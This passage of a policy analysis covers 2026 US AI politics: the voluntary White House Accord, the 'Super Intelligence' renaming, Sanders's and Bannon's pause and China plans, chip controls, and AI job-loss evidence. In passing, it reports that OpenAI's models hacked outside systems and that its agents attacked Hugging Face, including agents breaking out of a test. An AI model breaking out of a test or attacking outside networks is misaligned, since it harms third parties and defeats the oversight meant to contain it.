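Trump's reasons also vary in quality. AI's importance to the economy and the competition with China are real reasons not to slow down, and people who take the danger seriously still have to weigh them. But neither shows that the danger is a hoax, because a technology can be valuable, strategically important and hard to control at the same time, as nuclear power has been.

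Sacks supported the president by questioning the motives of those raising the alarm about AI. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported on September 16 that Sacks regarded the alarm as a political ploy and suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated". Coxon, however, had left before his stock options vested. Bannon also suspected the executives of exploiting the crisis, but a motive for exaggerating a risk is not evidence that the risk is imaginary.

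On the day of the assembly, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as colliding with "political intransigence" in Washington. At the time, Bannon's push for presidential action was blocked, as was Sanders's approach.

### The White House Accord and the renaming of AI

On September 29, Trump hosted the leading technology executives at the White House and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described a deliberately light, one-page text that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (AP, 2026) also described both internal and external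 reviews.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter both report that the commitments are voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". A moral obligation doesn't give the government the power to inspect or fine them. A company that lied about its audits might still face trouble under laws against deceiving customers or investors, but one that openly withdrew from the Accord would probably face none. The commitments don't cover developers that never signed.

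Trump signed an executive order the same day. The two documents are easy to confuse because both use the phrase "Super Intelligence", but *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) treated them as separate. The order has legal force only over federal agencies, which must say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of a new era. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, and Basu added that Trump asked Congress to put the new name into law.

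The new name could cause confusion. Sanders, Bannon and FLI use "superintelligence" for a future kind of system they want to prevent. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) pointed out in *AISN #83* that the phrase refers broadly to AI in the Accord. In the administration's language, a ban on "super intelligence" would sound like a ban on every chatbot and translation program. Sanders's bill has its own definition, so the order would not change what the bill prohibits, but opponents could more easily make it sound absurd.

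The people in the room disagreed about what the Accord had settled. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which Basu read as a declaration of success. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That goal may explain why Trump hosted a safety agreement despite calling the fears a hoax. Even if he thinks the danger is imaginary, he may want to reassure voters and customers who disagree.

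While the executives were promoting self-policing in Washington, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. Walker (2026), in *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord*, relayed critics' warnings that self-regulation would not be enough to prevent disastrous mistakes. OpenAI's record supports the critics. If its leaders ignored warnings from inside the company, more internal controls would help only if someone had the authority to overrule those leaders.

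### From the Accord to the December deadlines

The administration had considered a firmer measure. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organization for the companies that build the most advanced models. Wall Street has such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is industry-funded but can fine or expel brokers. It has that authority because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it and a government agency supervises it. An AI version created by executive order alone would have had trouble punishing a company that refused to join.

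On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). They are senior enough to get the president's attention, which Bannon's allies had been competing for since January. But Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies and does not regulate American companies, so the group would have to rely on other departments' legal powers.

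The Accord's first known deadlines came two months later. On December 3, the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The six are the original signers, except that SpaceX replaces xAI, which it has absorbed. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

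These dates make the Accord easier to check, because anyone will be able to ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor. But the deadlines are voluntary, like the Accord itself. Their order is also odd, because the auditors are supposed to be in place a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they will have no common standard to check the companies against. They could use that time to learn how each laboratory works, but passing an audit would mean little until the standards existed.

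### How far Trump met Bannon's demand

Trump's response supports Bannon's claim about speed. The White House and six rival companies produced the Accord two weeks after the assembly, while Congress was mostly away campaigning. But the Accord fell well short of the May letter, in which Bannon and his allies asked the government to test the most powerful models and require its approval before release. The Accord lets the companies hire their own auditors and decide whether to release their models. It also does not require them to slow development, which was the purpose of the executive action Bannon called for in September.

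The framework could still become a step toward what Bannon wanted. Its text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Trump could make part of it binding without Congress by making the audits a condition of federal contracts. By early December, he had announced only the voluntary deadlines.

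Basu's account of the signing quotes neither Bannon nor Sanders, but both had given their opinion of voluntary promises two weeks earlier. Sanders had found the companies' pledges insufficient, and his bill assumes that such promises will fail. The agreement lets the companies choose their own auditors and has the president's praise, which comes close to what Bannon had warned about. Criticizing it was harder for Bannon than for Sanders because Trump had compared the document to a constitution, though Bannon could blame the companies again.

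## China: a treaty or a technology cutoff

The White House Accord covers only American companies, so it leaves open what the United States should do if another country kept building while they slowed down. Sanders and Bannon disagreed more sharply about this than about anything else. Sanders wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to agree that both countries would stop, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology.

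By early December 2026, neither Sanders nor Bannon had got his way. Trump and Xi had met three times that year. They had agreed to keep talking about AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but they had set no limit on what anyone builds. The administration had tightened its chip controls but still let China buy some advanced chips.

### Sanders's route to a treaty

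On the evening of April 29, Sanders chaired a public meeting at the Capitol on the existential risks of AI. Two of the four speakers came from China: Xue Lan, who heads an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University (I-AIIG), and Zeng Yi, president of the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance. The others were Max Tegmark of FLI and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. According to *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), published by Xue's institute, all four thought that people could plausibly lose control of advanced AI and that current assessments may understate the risk. Xue proposed "safe zones" where American and Chinese researchers could develop safety technology and monitor risks together.

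Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticized Sanders for including scientists from China. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported his reply that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. That is a fair answer to people who object to the conversation itself, but it doesn't settle how useful the conversation is. Neither Xue nor Zeng could commit Beijing to anything, and agreement among four experts is a poor guide to what two governments would sign. Meetings like this can still help governments reach agreements later. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting at the Pugwash conferences in 1957, six years before their governments signed the first treaty limiting nuclear tests.

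On May 11, just before Trump flew to Beijing, Sanders asked the U.S. and Chinese leaders in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* to let top scientists share technical information and draw up "AI redlines" about dangerous behavior. He also asked them to make sure AI models are safe and to make progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence.

By the time of the assembly, he also wanted the treaty to include a pause on advanced AI. That made the treaty much harder to get, because a pause would stop work that companies in both countries are doing now. A ban on superintelligence would prohibit something neither country has yet.

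### Bannon's quarantine

Bannon wanted the cutoff to come before any regulation at home. Curi quoted him demanding "no chips" for China and no stealing of American technology. He also spoke of quarantining "every aspect of the ecosystem", which suggests something wider than a chip embargo. This could include rented computing power, software, joint research and perhaps Chinese researchers in American laboratories, but Curi does not report how far Bannon meant to go.

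He had favored economic pressure on China before. In September 2025 he urged Trump to tighten sanctions on Iranian oil to cut off China's energy supply, according to the Washington Examiner's *Steve Bannon gives four recommendations to Trump at NatCon conference*. But he also distrusted people who used China as an argument. In The Harvard Salient's 2025 *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, he complained about what "the oligarchs" were telling Americans about the Chinese Communist Party and AI.

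These two attitudes are more compatible than they seem. The industry's standard objection to regulation, which Speaker Johnson repeated on the day of the assembly, is that America would lose the race. A company could hardly make it if its rival lacked the chips to catch up. This may be why Bannon put China first, though news reports of his speech do not quote him saying so.

### Racing and pausing as a choice for two countries

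A simple model from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, helps distinguish the two plans. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race or pause, and neither can see the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Higher numbers are better, and for now they leave out the possibility that anyone loses control of AI.

| | China pauses | China races |
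|---|---|---|
| US pauses | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| US races | US 4, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Whatever China does, the United States does better by racing. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if China pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. The AI laboratories face the same prisoner's dilemma, but no government has the authority to impose a rule on both the United States and China.

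Sanders would reject the assumption about control. If a race is so dangerous that both countries lose 2 points whenever either one races, then racing alone is worth 2. That is less than the 3 from a joint pause, so neither country wants to cheat. But a country that expects the other to race will still race too, because racing gets it −1 and pausing gets it −2. Fear of superintelligence gives both countries a reason to keep a pause, but each still has to believe the other is keeping it.

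Inspections could provide that assurance, and they could work even between governments that think the danger is a hoax. Go back to the payoffs in the table, and let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch a secret race early. The other country then starts racing again and both end up with 1. A country that cheats can expect

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4 = 4 − 3*p*

This is less than 3 when *p* is above one third. If winning alone is worth 10 instead of 4, the cheater expects 10 − 9*p*, and inspectors have to succeed more than 78 percent of the time. The more a government thinks it would gain by winning, the better the inspections have to be. Trump had told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, which implies a very large gain.

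Denying China chips has a different effect. Suppose China can still race, but only slowly, and its program creates no danger of its own for some years. The United States then loses less than before by pausing while China races, and it does better by racing. The next table, also the author's own illustration, shows only the American payoffs.

| American choice | China pauses | China races with few chips |
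|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 2 |
| Race, if losing control is not a worry | 4 | 3 |
| Race, if it carries the 2-point danger | 2 | 1 |

A president who is worried about losing control of AI will pause whatever China does, while one who isn't worried will race. The president who races also gains little from a treaty, because racing against a weak rival already gives him the 3 points he would get from a joint pause.

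Bannon shares Sanders's fear of catastrophe, and the best argument for his order of steps is that a successful technology cutoff would let America slow down without Xi signing a treaty. But Trump would carry out the cutoff, and because he thinks the danger is a hoax, he would use it to try to win the AI race.

### How inspectors could check a pause

Sanders's model for a treaty is the one Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, which banned a class of nuclear missiles. Inspectors from each side watched the other destroy its missiles, nearly 2,700 in all, and were stationed outside one of the other's missile plants. The treaty worked for decades, until the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

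Inspectors could count missiles, but anyone can copy a finished AI model in minutes. They would do better to count chips, because training a powerful model takes a great many of them. How many depends on where the treaty draws the line. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second on paper and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. The number needed to reach the threshold in Sanders's bill, 10^25 operations, in 100 days is therefore roughly

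10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400 × 100) ≈ 2,900 chips

That many chips would use about four megawatts of electricity and fit into an ordinary-looking building. A training run a hundred times larger would take about 290,000 chips and more than 400 megawatts, as much as a mid-sized power station produces, and would be hard to hide from satellites. A pause that started at 10^25 would therefore need inspectors inside many ordinary data centers in both countries. Starting it at 10^27 would make it far easier to check but would allow much more powerful systems.

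Inspectors would need to find the chips and also see records of what they were doing, because a data center used to answer customers' questions looks much like one used to train a new model. Neither government would readily show the other these records, which could reveal commercial and military secrets. Engineers may find ways to confirm how a chip has been used without exposing the work itself, but no two rival powers have yet relied on such a system.

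### How well the chip controls have worked

Washington bans sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China, but it has never adopted Bannon's position of "no chips." In November, Bessent said the best chip China could buy with a license was still the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

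Chinese companies could also use better chips without importing them, by renting American chips in data centers abroad, because the controls covered only physical exports. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reported that Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, had introduced a bill the year before to close this gap, and that the House had passed it. Chinese companies might also get chips through overseas subsidiaries. The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* described Commerce Department guidance against this, but the guidance let existing data centers keep running, and experts still worried about front companies.

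The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how slow enforcement can be. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to Tang, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. In November 2026 Bessent was still complaining that Commerce was late in restricting exports to it. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. If even a modest part of that reached China, the controls failed to stop a very large volume of chips.

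On November 16, three days before Trump was to meet Xi again, Commerce issued a 132-page rule on remote access. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, set out its main provisions:

- Suppliers need a license for any data center, anywhere in the world, that serves companies based in China and certain other countries, above a set amount of computing power. Centers that already have such customers get 90 days to obtain one.
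- Exporters need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

The limit is fairly strict. It is 12 million units of a measure called total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100 chips at about 15,800 units each. On the arithmetic above, that many chips would need more than a year to reach 10^25 operations. A Chinese company could still try to spread its work over several smaller centers or hide behind a front company, so the rule also requires data centers to find out who owns and controls their customers.

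Tang reported that the rule took effect immediately, but Stan, who cites the text, wrote that it would take effect when published in the Federal Register. Either way, the 90 days run into February 2027, so nobody could know by early December how well the rule worked. Senators were considering bills that would let Congress review chip licenses, make Commerce track chips, and compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

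Bessent thought China's chipmakers were probably many years behind, but he also warned that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models. The controls may well have slowed China down, but by his account they did not keep it from building models that worry U.S. officials. He added that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. That may please people who want no chips to go to China, but if China is buying few American chips, it has less to lose from a cutoff.

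Chip rules don't stop Chinese engineers from reading published American research or downloading models such as Meta's Llama, so a full quarantine would have to block those too.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May, before Sanders made his appeal, that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first of their kind under Trump.

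Xi came to Washington on September 24, nine days after the assembly. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, but there were no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments", according to Mills' *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026). Mills also reported that Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI unchanged, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control.

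The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reported that some analysts nonetheless thought the channel mattered more than the summit's trade results. They have a point. If American AI agents broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could prevent a dangerous mistake. But the channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and Sanders wanted to stop companies from building the systems that might cause it.

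The leaders met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump said afterward that they favored at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation. He also said the two had talked about "SI", or super intelligence. Since his administration uses that name for all AI, the remark does not show that they discussed the kind of system Sanders wants to ban.

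The most definite result came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which would exclude many smaller ones, such as a single drone strike. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The new agreement goes further than one Joe Biden and Xi made in 2024, which said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent had criticized Sanders in April for bringing in Chinese scientists, yet he now counted an AI agreement with Xi among the trip's major achievements.

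### Whether a cutoff would end the talks

The record of 2026 suggests that a technology cutoff need not wreck the chances of a treaty. In early August, China answered American restrictions with countermeasures, including tighter export controls on drone parts, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). Xi still went to Washington in September. In October, the US government told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and Beijing protested, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

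China's foreign ministry called the November chip rule economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what Xi and Trump had agreed and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen.

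China has so far complained about chip controls but kept talking, which has required little of it. A treaty that put foreign inspectors in Chinese data centers would require far more, and Bannon's quarantine would be much harsher than anything Washington has tried. The commerce ministry's complaint would also matter more in treaty talks, because a government that suspects the other side of going back on its word has less reason to open its data centers.

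China has begun to restrict its own technology too. On October 16 it published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, whose export it would ban or restrict. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, AI agents that serve defense or key infrastructure, and some designs for advanced AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft applies to models that companies deploy overseas but not to access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), so foreigners could keep using many Chinese models online.

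According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), the list was still a draft at the end of October, but companies had been required to register some transfers in advance since the 16th. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) described the list as routine and not aimed at any particular country. Whatever the motive, the draft would give Beijing controls of its own to bargain with.

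Washington could in principle use its chip controls as leverage for a treaty, offering to relax them if China accepted a pause and inspections. Some conservatives already judge diplomacy in these terms. In a brief before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026) argued that the summit's success should depend on whether it strengthened American leverage and avoided strategic concessions.

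Such a bargain would give China the chips it would need to break the pause. The United States could reduce that risk by selling them only to data centers that inspectors may enter. It is also doubtful that Beijing would value the offer, because China is ordering few of the chips it can already buy. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators argued before the September summit that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. If Beijing believed this, it would concede little in exchange for relief from the controls.

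Sanders's treaty would be easier to verify if Washington first adopted some of the chip controls Bannon wants. The November rule requires data centers to identify their customers and requires exempt American companies to file monthly reports, and one of the Senate proposals would have Commerce track the chips. Inspectors checking a pause would need much the same information. These records cover only American chips, though, and will become less complete as China makes more of its own.

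Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs were the main issue left over from Shenzhen.

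## Jobs and public ownership of AI companies

Sanders also warns that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs while a few shareholders keep the proceeds. The job estimate came from an OpenAI model. By late 2026 the visible losses were far smaller, and the clearest sign of trouble was that companies were hiring fewer young people. As a remedy, Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would give the public half of every large AI company. Bannon also objects to how the companies divide risk and profit, and Trump has shown some interest in public stakes.

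### The source of "tens of millions of jobs"

*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report by Sanders's staff on the Senate HELP Committee, estimated that 97 million jobs would be lost over ten years, almost two thirds of the roughly 152 million that existed in 2023. Sanders drew on the report when he warned that AI would let companies "wipe out tens of millions of decent-paying jobs" (quoted in Sullivan, *The US could lose 100 million jobs in the next 10 years*, 2025). He used much the same phrase at the assembly.

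The staff took 15,638 tasks across 774 occupations from O*NET, a federal catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether AI or machines could do each task within ten years. The possible answers were that automation was impossible, possible with a human involved, partly possible or fully possible. The staff gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones and combined the ratings into a score for each occupation. They then converted each score into a percentage of workers replaced and multiplied it by the occupation's 2023 employment.

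Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people and has four core tasks and two supplemental ones. The core tasks carry 8 of the 10 points. If the model rates two core tasks and one supplemental task as fully automatable and the rest as impossible to automate, the occupation scores 5 out of 10. On the simplest conversion, that score means 50,000 lost jobs.

The weak point is the inference from automated tasks to lost jobs. An employer whose staff save half their time might dismiss half of them, but might also cut prices and serve more customers. The number of American bank tellers kept rising for years after cash machines spread, partly because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The method also ignores cost, although the projected loss of 89 percent of fast-food and counter jobs and 40 percent of nursing jobs would require robots cheaper than the people they replace.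 The report says nobody knows what will happen and calls its estimate "one potential future".

In June 2026 Goldman Sachs raised its estimate of the jobs that generative AI could displace to just over 9 percent, or 15 million, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). That is less than a sixth of the Senate figure and falls short of "tens of millions", but it would exceed the nearly 9 million jobs the United States lost in and after the 2008 financial crisis.

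### Employment in November 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent because about 178,000 people left the labor force. The official rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it can fall when discouraged workers stop looking.

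Neither number is much evidence of AI's effect on jobs. Government and the leisure and hospitality industry accounted for much of the decline, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) pointed to high interest rates and inflation. One economist Rainey quoted thought employers were running out of people to hire, since the labor force had shrunk by a million in a year.

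An unemployment rate of 4.0 percent rules out mass unemployment so far. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. A year and a half later there was no sign of that, though the end of his forecast period was still more than three years away.

### What layoff counts miss and overstate

Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers lay off or discharge in an ordinary month.

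The count misses jobs that disappear without an announcement, such as when a company freezes hiring, leaves a vacancy unadvertised or lets a team shrink as people retire. Goldman's own model, which is meant to capture more of these losses, estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in AI-affected industries as of June. The Senate estimate would require an average loss of about 808,000 a month for ten years.

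The count can also be too high, because it relies on the reasons companies give. Executives may prefer to attribute cuts to AI when they were caused by weak sales or earlier overhiring, a practice known as "AI washing". Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Yale Budget Lab, a research center, had found the labor market largely stable and fears about AI's current effects "largely speculative". Other companies cut staff to pay for AI equipment. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoffs, said the money for those roles is going to AI whether or not AI takes over the work.

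Challenger's monthly figures are another reason for caution. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned job cuts in May but only 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace workers did not fall that much in five months, so the figures must partly reflect a few large announcements and changes in how companies explain their cuts.

Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centers was 319,000 above its normal trend. This gain does not cancel out the layoffs, because the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished and mostly go to people other than those laid off. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that, among people who lose their jobs, workers aged 35 and over were hit hardest.

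### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from payroll records. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could affect, mainly using an earlier study in which GPT-4 rated tasks. Sanders's staff also built on that study, but the Stanford researchers used its ratings only to sort occupations and then checked what happened to employment.

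Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups. It grew about 10 percent in the other three. The gap is therefore

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%

This means that employment of young workers in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, not from workers losing their jobs. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose about 6 percent.

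Sanders blurred this distinction in his Fox News op-ed, *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, which cited an earlier version of the study as finding a 16 percent decline in young workers' employment in exposed jobs. That figure was also relative to less exposed workers, and the actual decline was smaller.

Some details of the study suggest that AI is the cause. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people use it to help them do their work. The gap also kept widening, from 15 percent in July 2025, long after interest rates had peaked. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim to have shown that AI caused the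 gap.

Other studies have found mixed results. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but some evidence of slower hiring of young workers. Brookings described one study in which unemployment rose less in exposed occupations, and another in which job postings fell more in those occupations. However, the postings began falling in 2022, which is early for generative AI to be the cause.

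These results make it plausible that AI is eliminating some entry-level jobs, but they give little support to a forecast of 97 million. They can't refute it either, because most of the ten years are still ahead and AI agents improved greatly in 2026 alone. Sanders could still argue for public ownership if the number were much smaller, because his case depends mainly on who he thinks created AI's value.

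### How the public would get half

Sanders argued in a June 1 New York Times op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, that AI companies built their products from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He compared this shared knowledge to the oil that finances public funds in Norway and Alaska. He introduced his bill on June 18.

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI, including sellers of AI chips, data center operators and makers of advanced robots as well as developers such as OpenAI. A developer would count if it had trained a model with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold Sanders later used for his pause. The Treasury would adjust the computing threshold every year as training methods improved.

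Each company would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held 50 percent of every class of stock. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, so existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. The bill also taxes every later issue of stock, including shares for employees, although Sanders calls the transfer a one-time tax. A company that sold ten new shares to investors would have to give the government another ten.

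Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. Google would have to disentangle its AI from its search engine in that time, whereas AT&T took about two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982.

A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose representatives for the companies' boards. The president would nominate its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party. With half of the votes, the commission could block a decision but could not impose one if all the other shareholders opposed it. Its board representatives could put safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit without breaking their duties to the company.

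Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year on direct payments, health care, education and housing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, promises more than $1,000 for everyone in the country. That figure is annual, although Reason's headline, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), made it monthly. Monthly payments of that size would use up a $7 trillion fund in less than two years.

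### What half of Anthropic would pay

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day, according to AP's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Suppose the bill had applied at that value and the United States had 340 million people:

- Public stake: $1.75 trillion ÷ 2 = $875 billion
- Stake per person: $875 billion ÷ 340 million ≈ $2,570
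- Annual payout: 5% × $875 billion = $43.75 billion
- Payout per person: $43.75 billion ÷ 340 million ≈ $129 a year

These sums depend on the company's total value staying the same. The shares closed at roughly $97, about 17 percent above the offer price, which implies there were about 18 billion shares. Issuing another 18 billion would cut the price to about $48.50 without bringing Anthropic any money. The price would probably fall further if investors expected the commission to sacrifice profits.

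The $875 billion would be stock, not money the government could spend. A company's market value is its recent share price multiplied by its total number of shares, but the owners could not all sell at that price. To sell 5 percent of its holding in the first year, the fund would have to find buyers for about 900 million Anthropic shares. Anthropic sold 980 million in its base offering, the largest on record. If the fund sold 5 percent of its remaining shares each year, the public would own about 30 percent of the company after ten years.

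The bill does not require the fund to sell shares, so the fund could keep them and make the payments from dividends. But Anthropic would have to pay the same dividend on the other half of its shares, so it would need $87.5 billion a year. Only a handful of companies in the world earn that much. Congress could also borrow the money for the payments, but then taxpayers would owe the debt.

Norway and Alaska avoided much of this problem because they put cash from oil into a wide range of investments, while Sanders's fund would hold shares in a single industry. Even Alaska's payments vary, falling from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill.

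### Objections to the plan

Critics have a strong legal argument in the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that this requirement applied to a program that made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one year. Sanders's side could answer that the raisin program was not a tax and courts rarely treat taxes as takings. Calling the transfer an excise tax supports that argument, but a court might still decide that demanding half of a company is a taking.

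The economic objection is that fewer people would invest. A company with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would lose half its stock, so many companies would stop growing or sell themselves before reaching the threshold. The continuing tax on new shares would also make it much harder to raise money for chips. Sanders could reply that he wants AI to develop more slowly, but that doesn't answer the complaint of a small robotics company whose AI poses no risk of escaping human control.

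American Action Forum, a center-right policy group, worries about the bill's effect on competition. Federal antitrust law forbids one person to sit on the boards of two rival companies, because shared directors make it easier to fix prices or divide markets. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but the group doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the public's representatives have the same official goals. The commission would have to publish its votes, which would expose some abuses but probably not private conversations between directors.

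Sanders might want some coordination. A common owner could push the laboratories to slow down together, and Amodei had said they needed the government's help to do that. When he announced the bill, Sanders said that the American people must be able to slow AI down. As written, though, the ban on coordination could prevent the commission from pushing for a joint slowdown, which is how it would be most useful for safety.

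Public ownership also gives the government a reason to keep AI growing. Sanders's September bill would stop the leading companies from developing more advanced models, which would probably reduce the value of the fund and everyone's payments. Voters may object to smaller payments. Alaska's governor cut the oil dividend in 2016, and two years later Mike Dunleavy won the office after promising to restore it.

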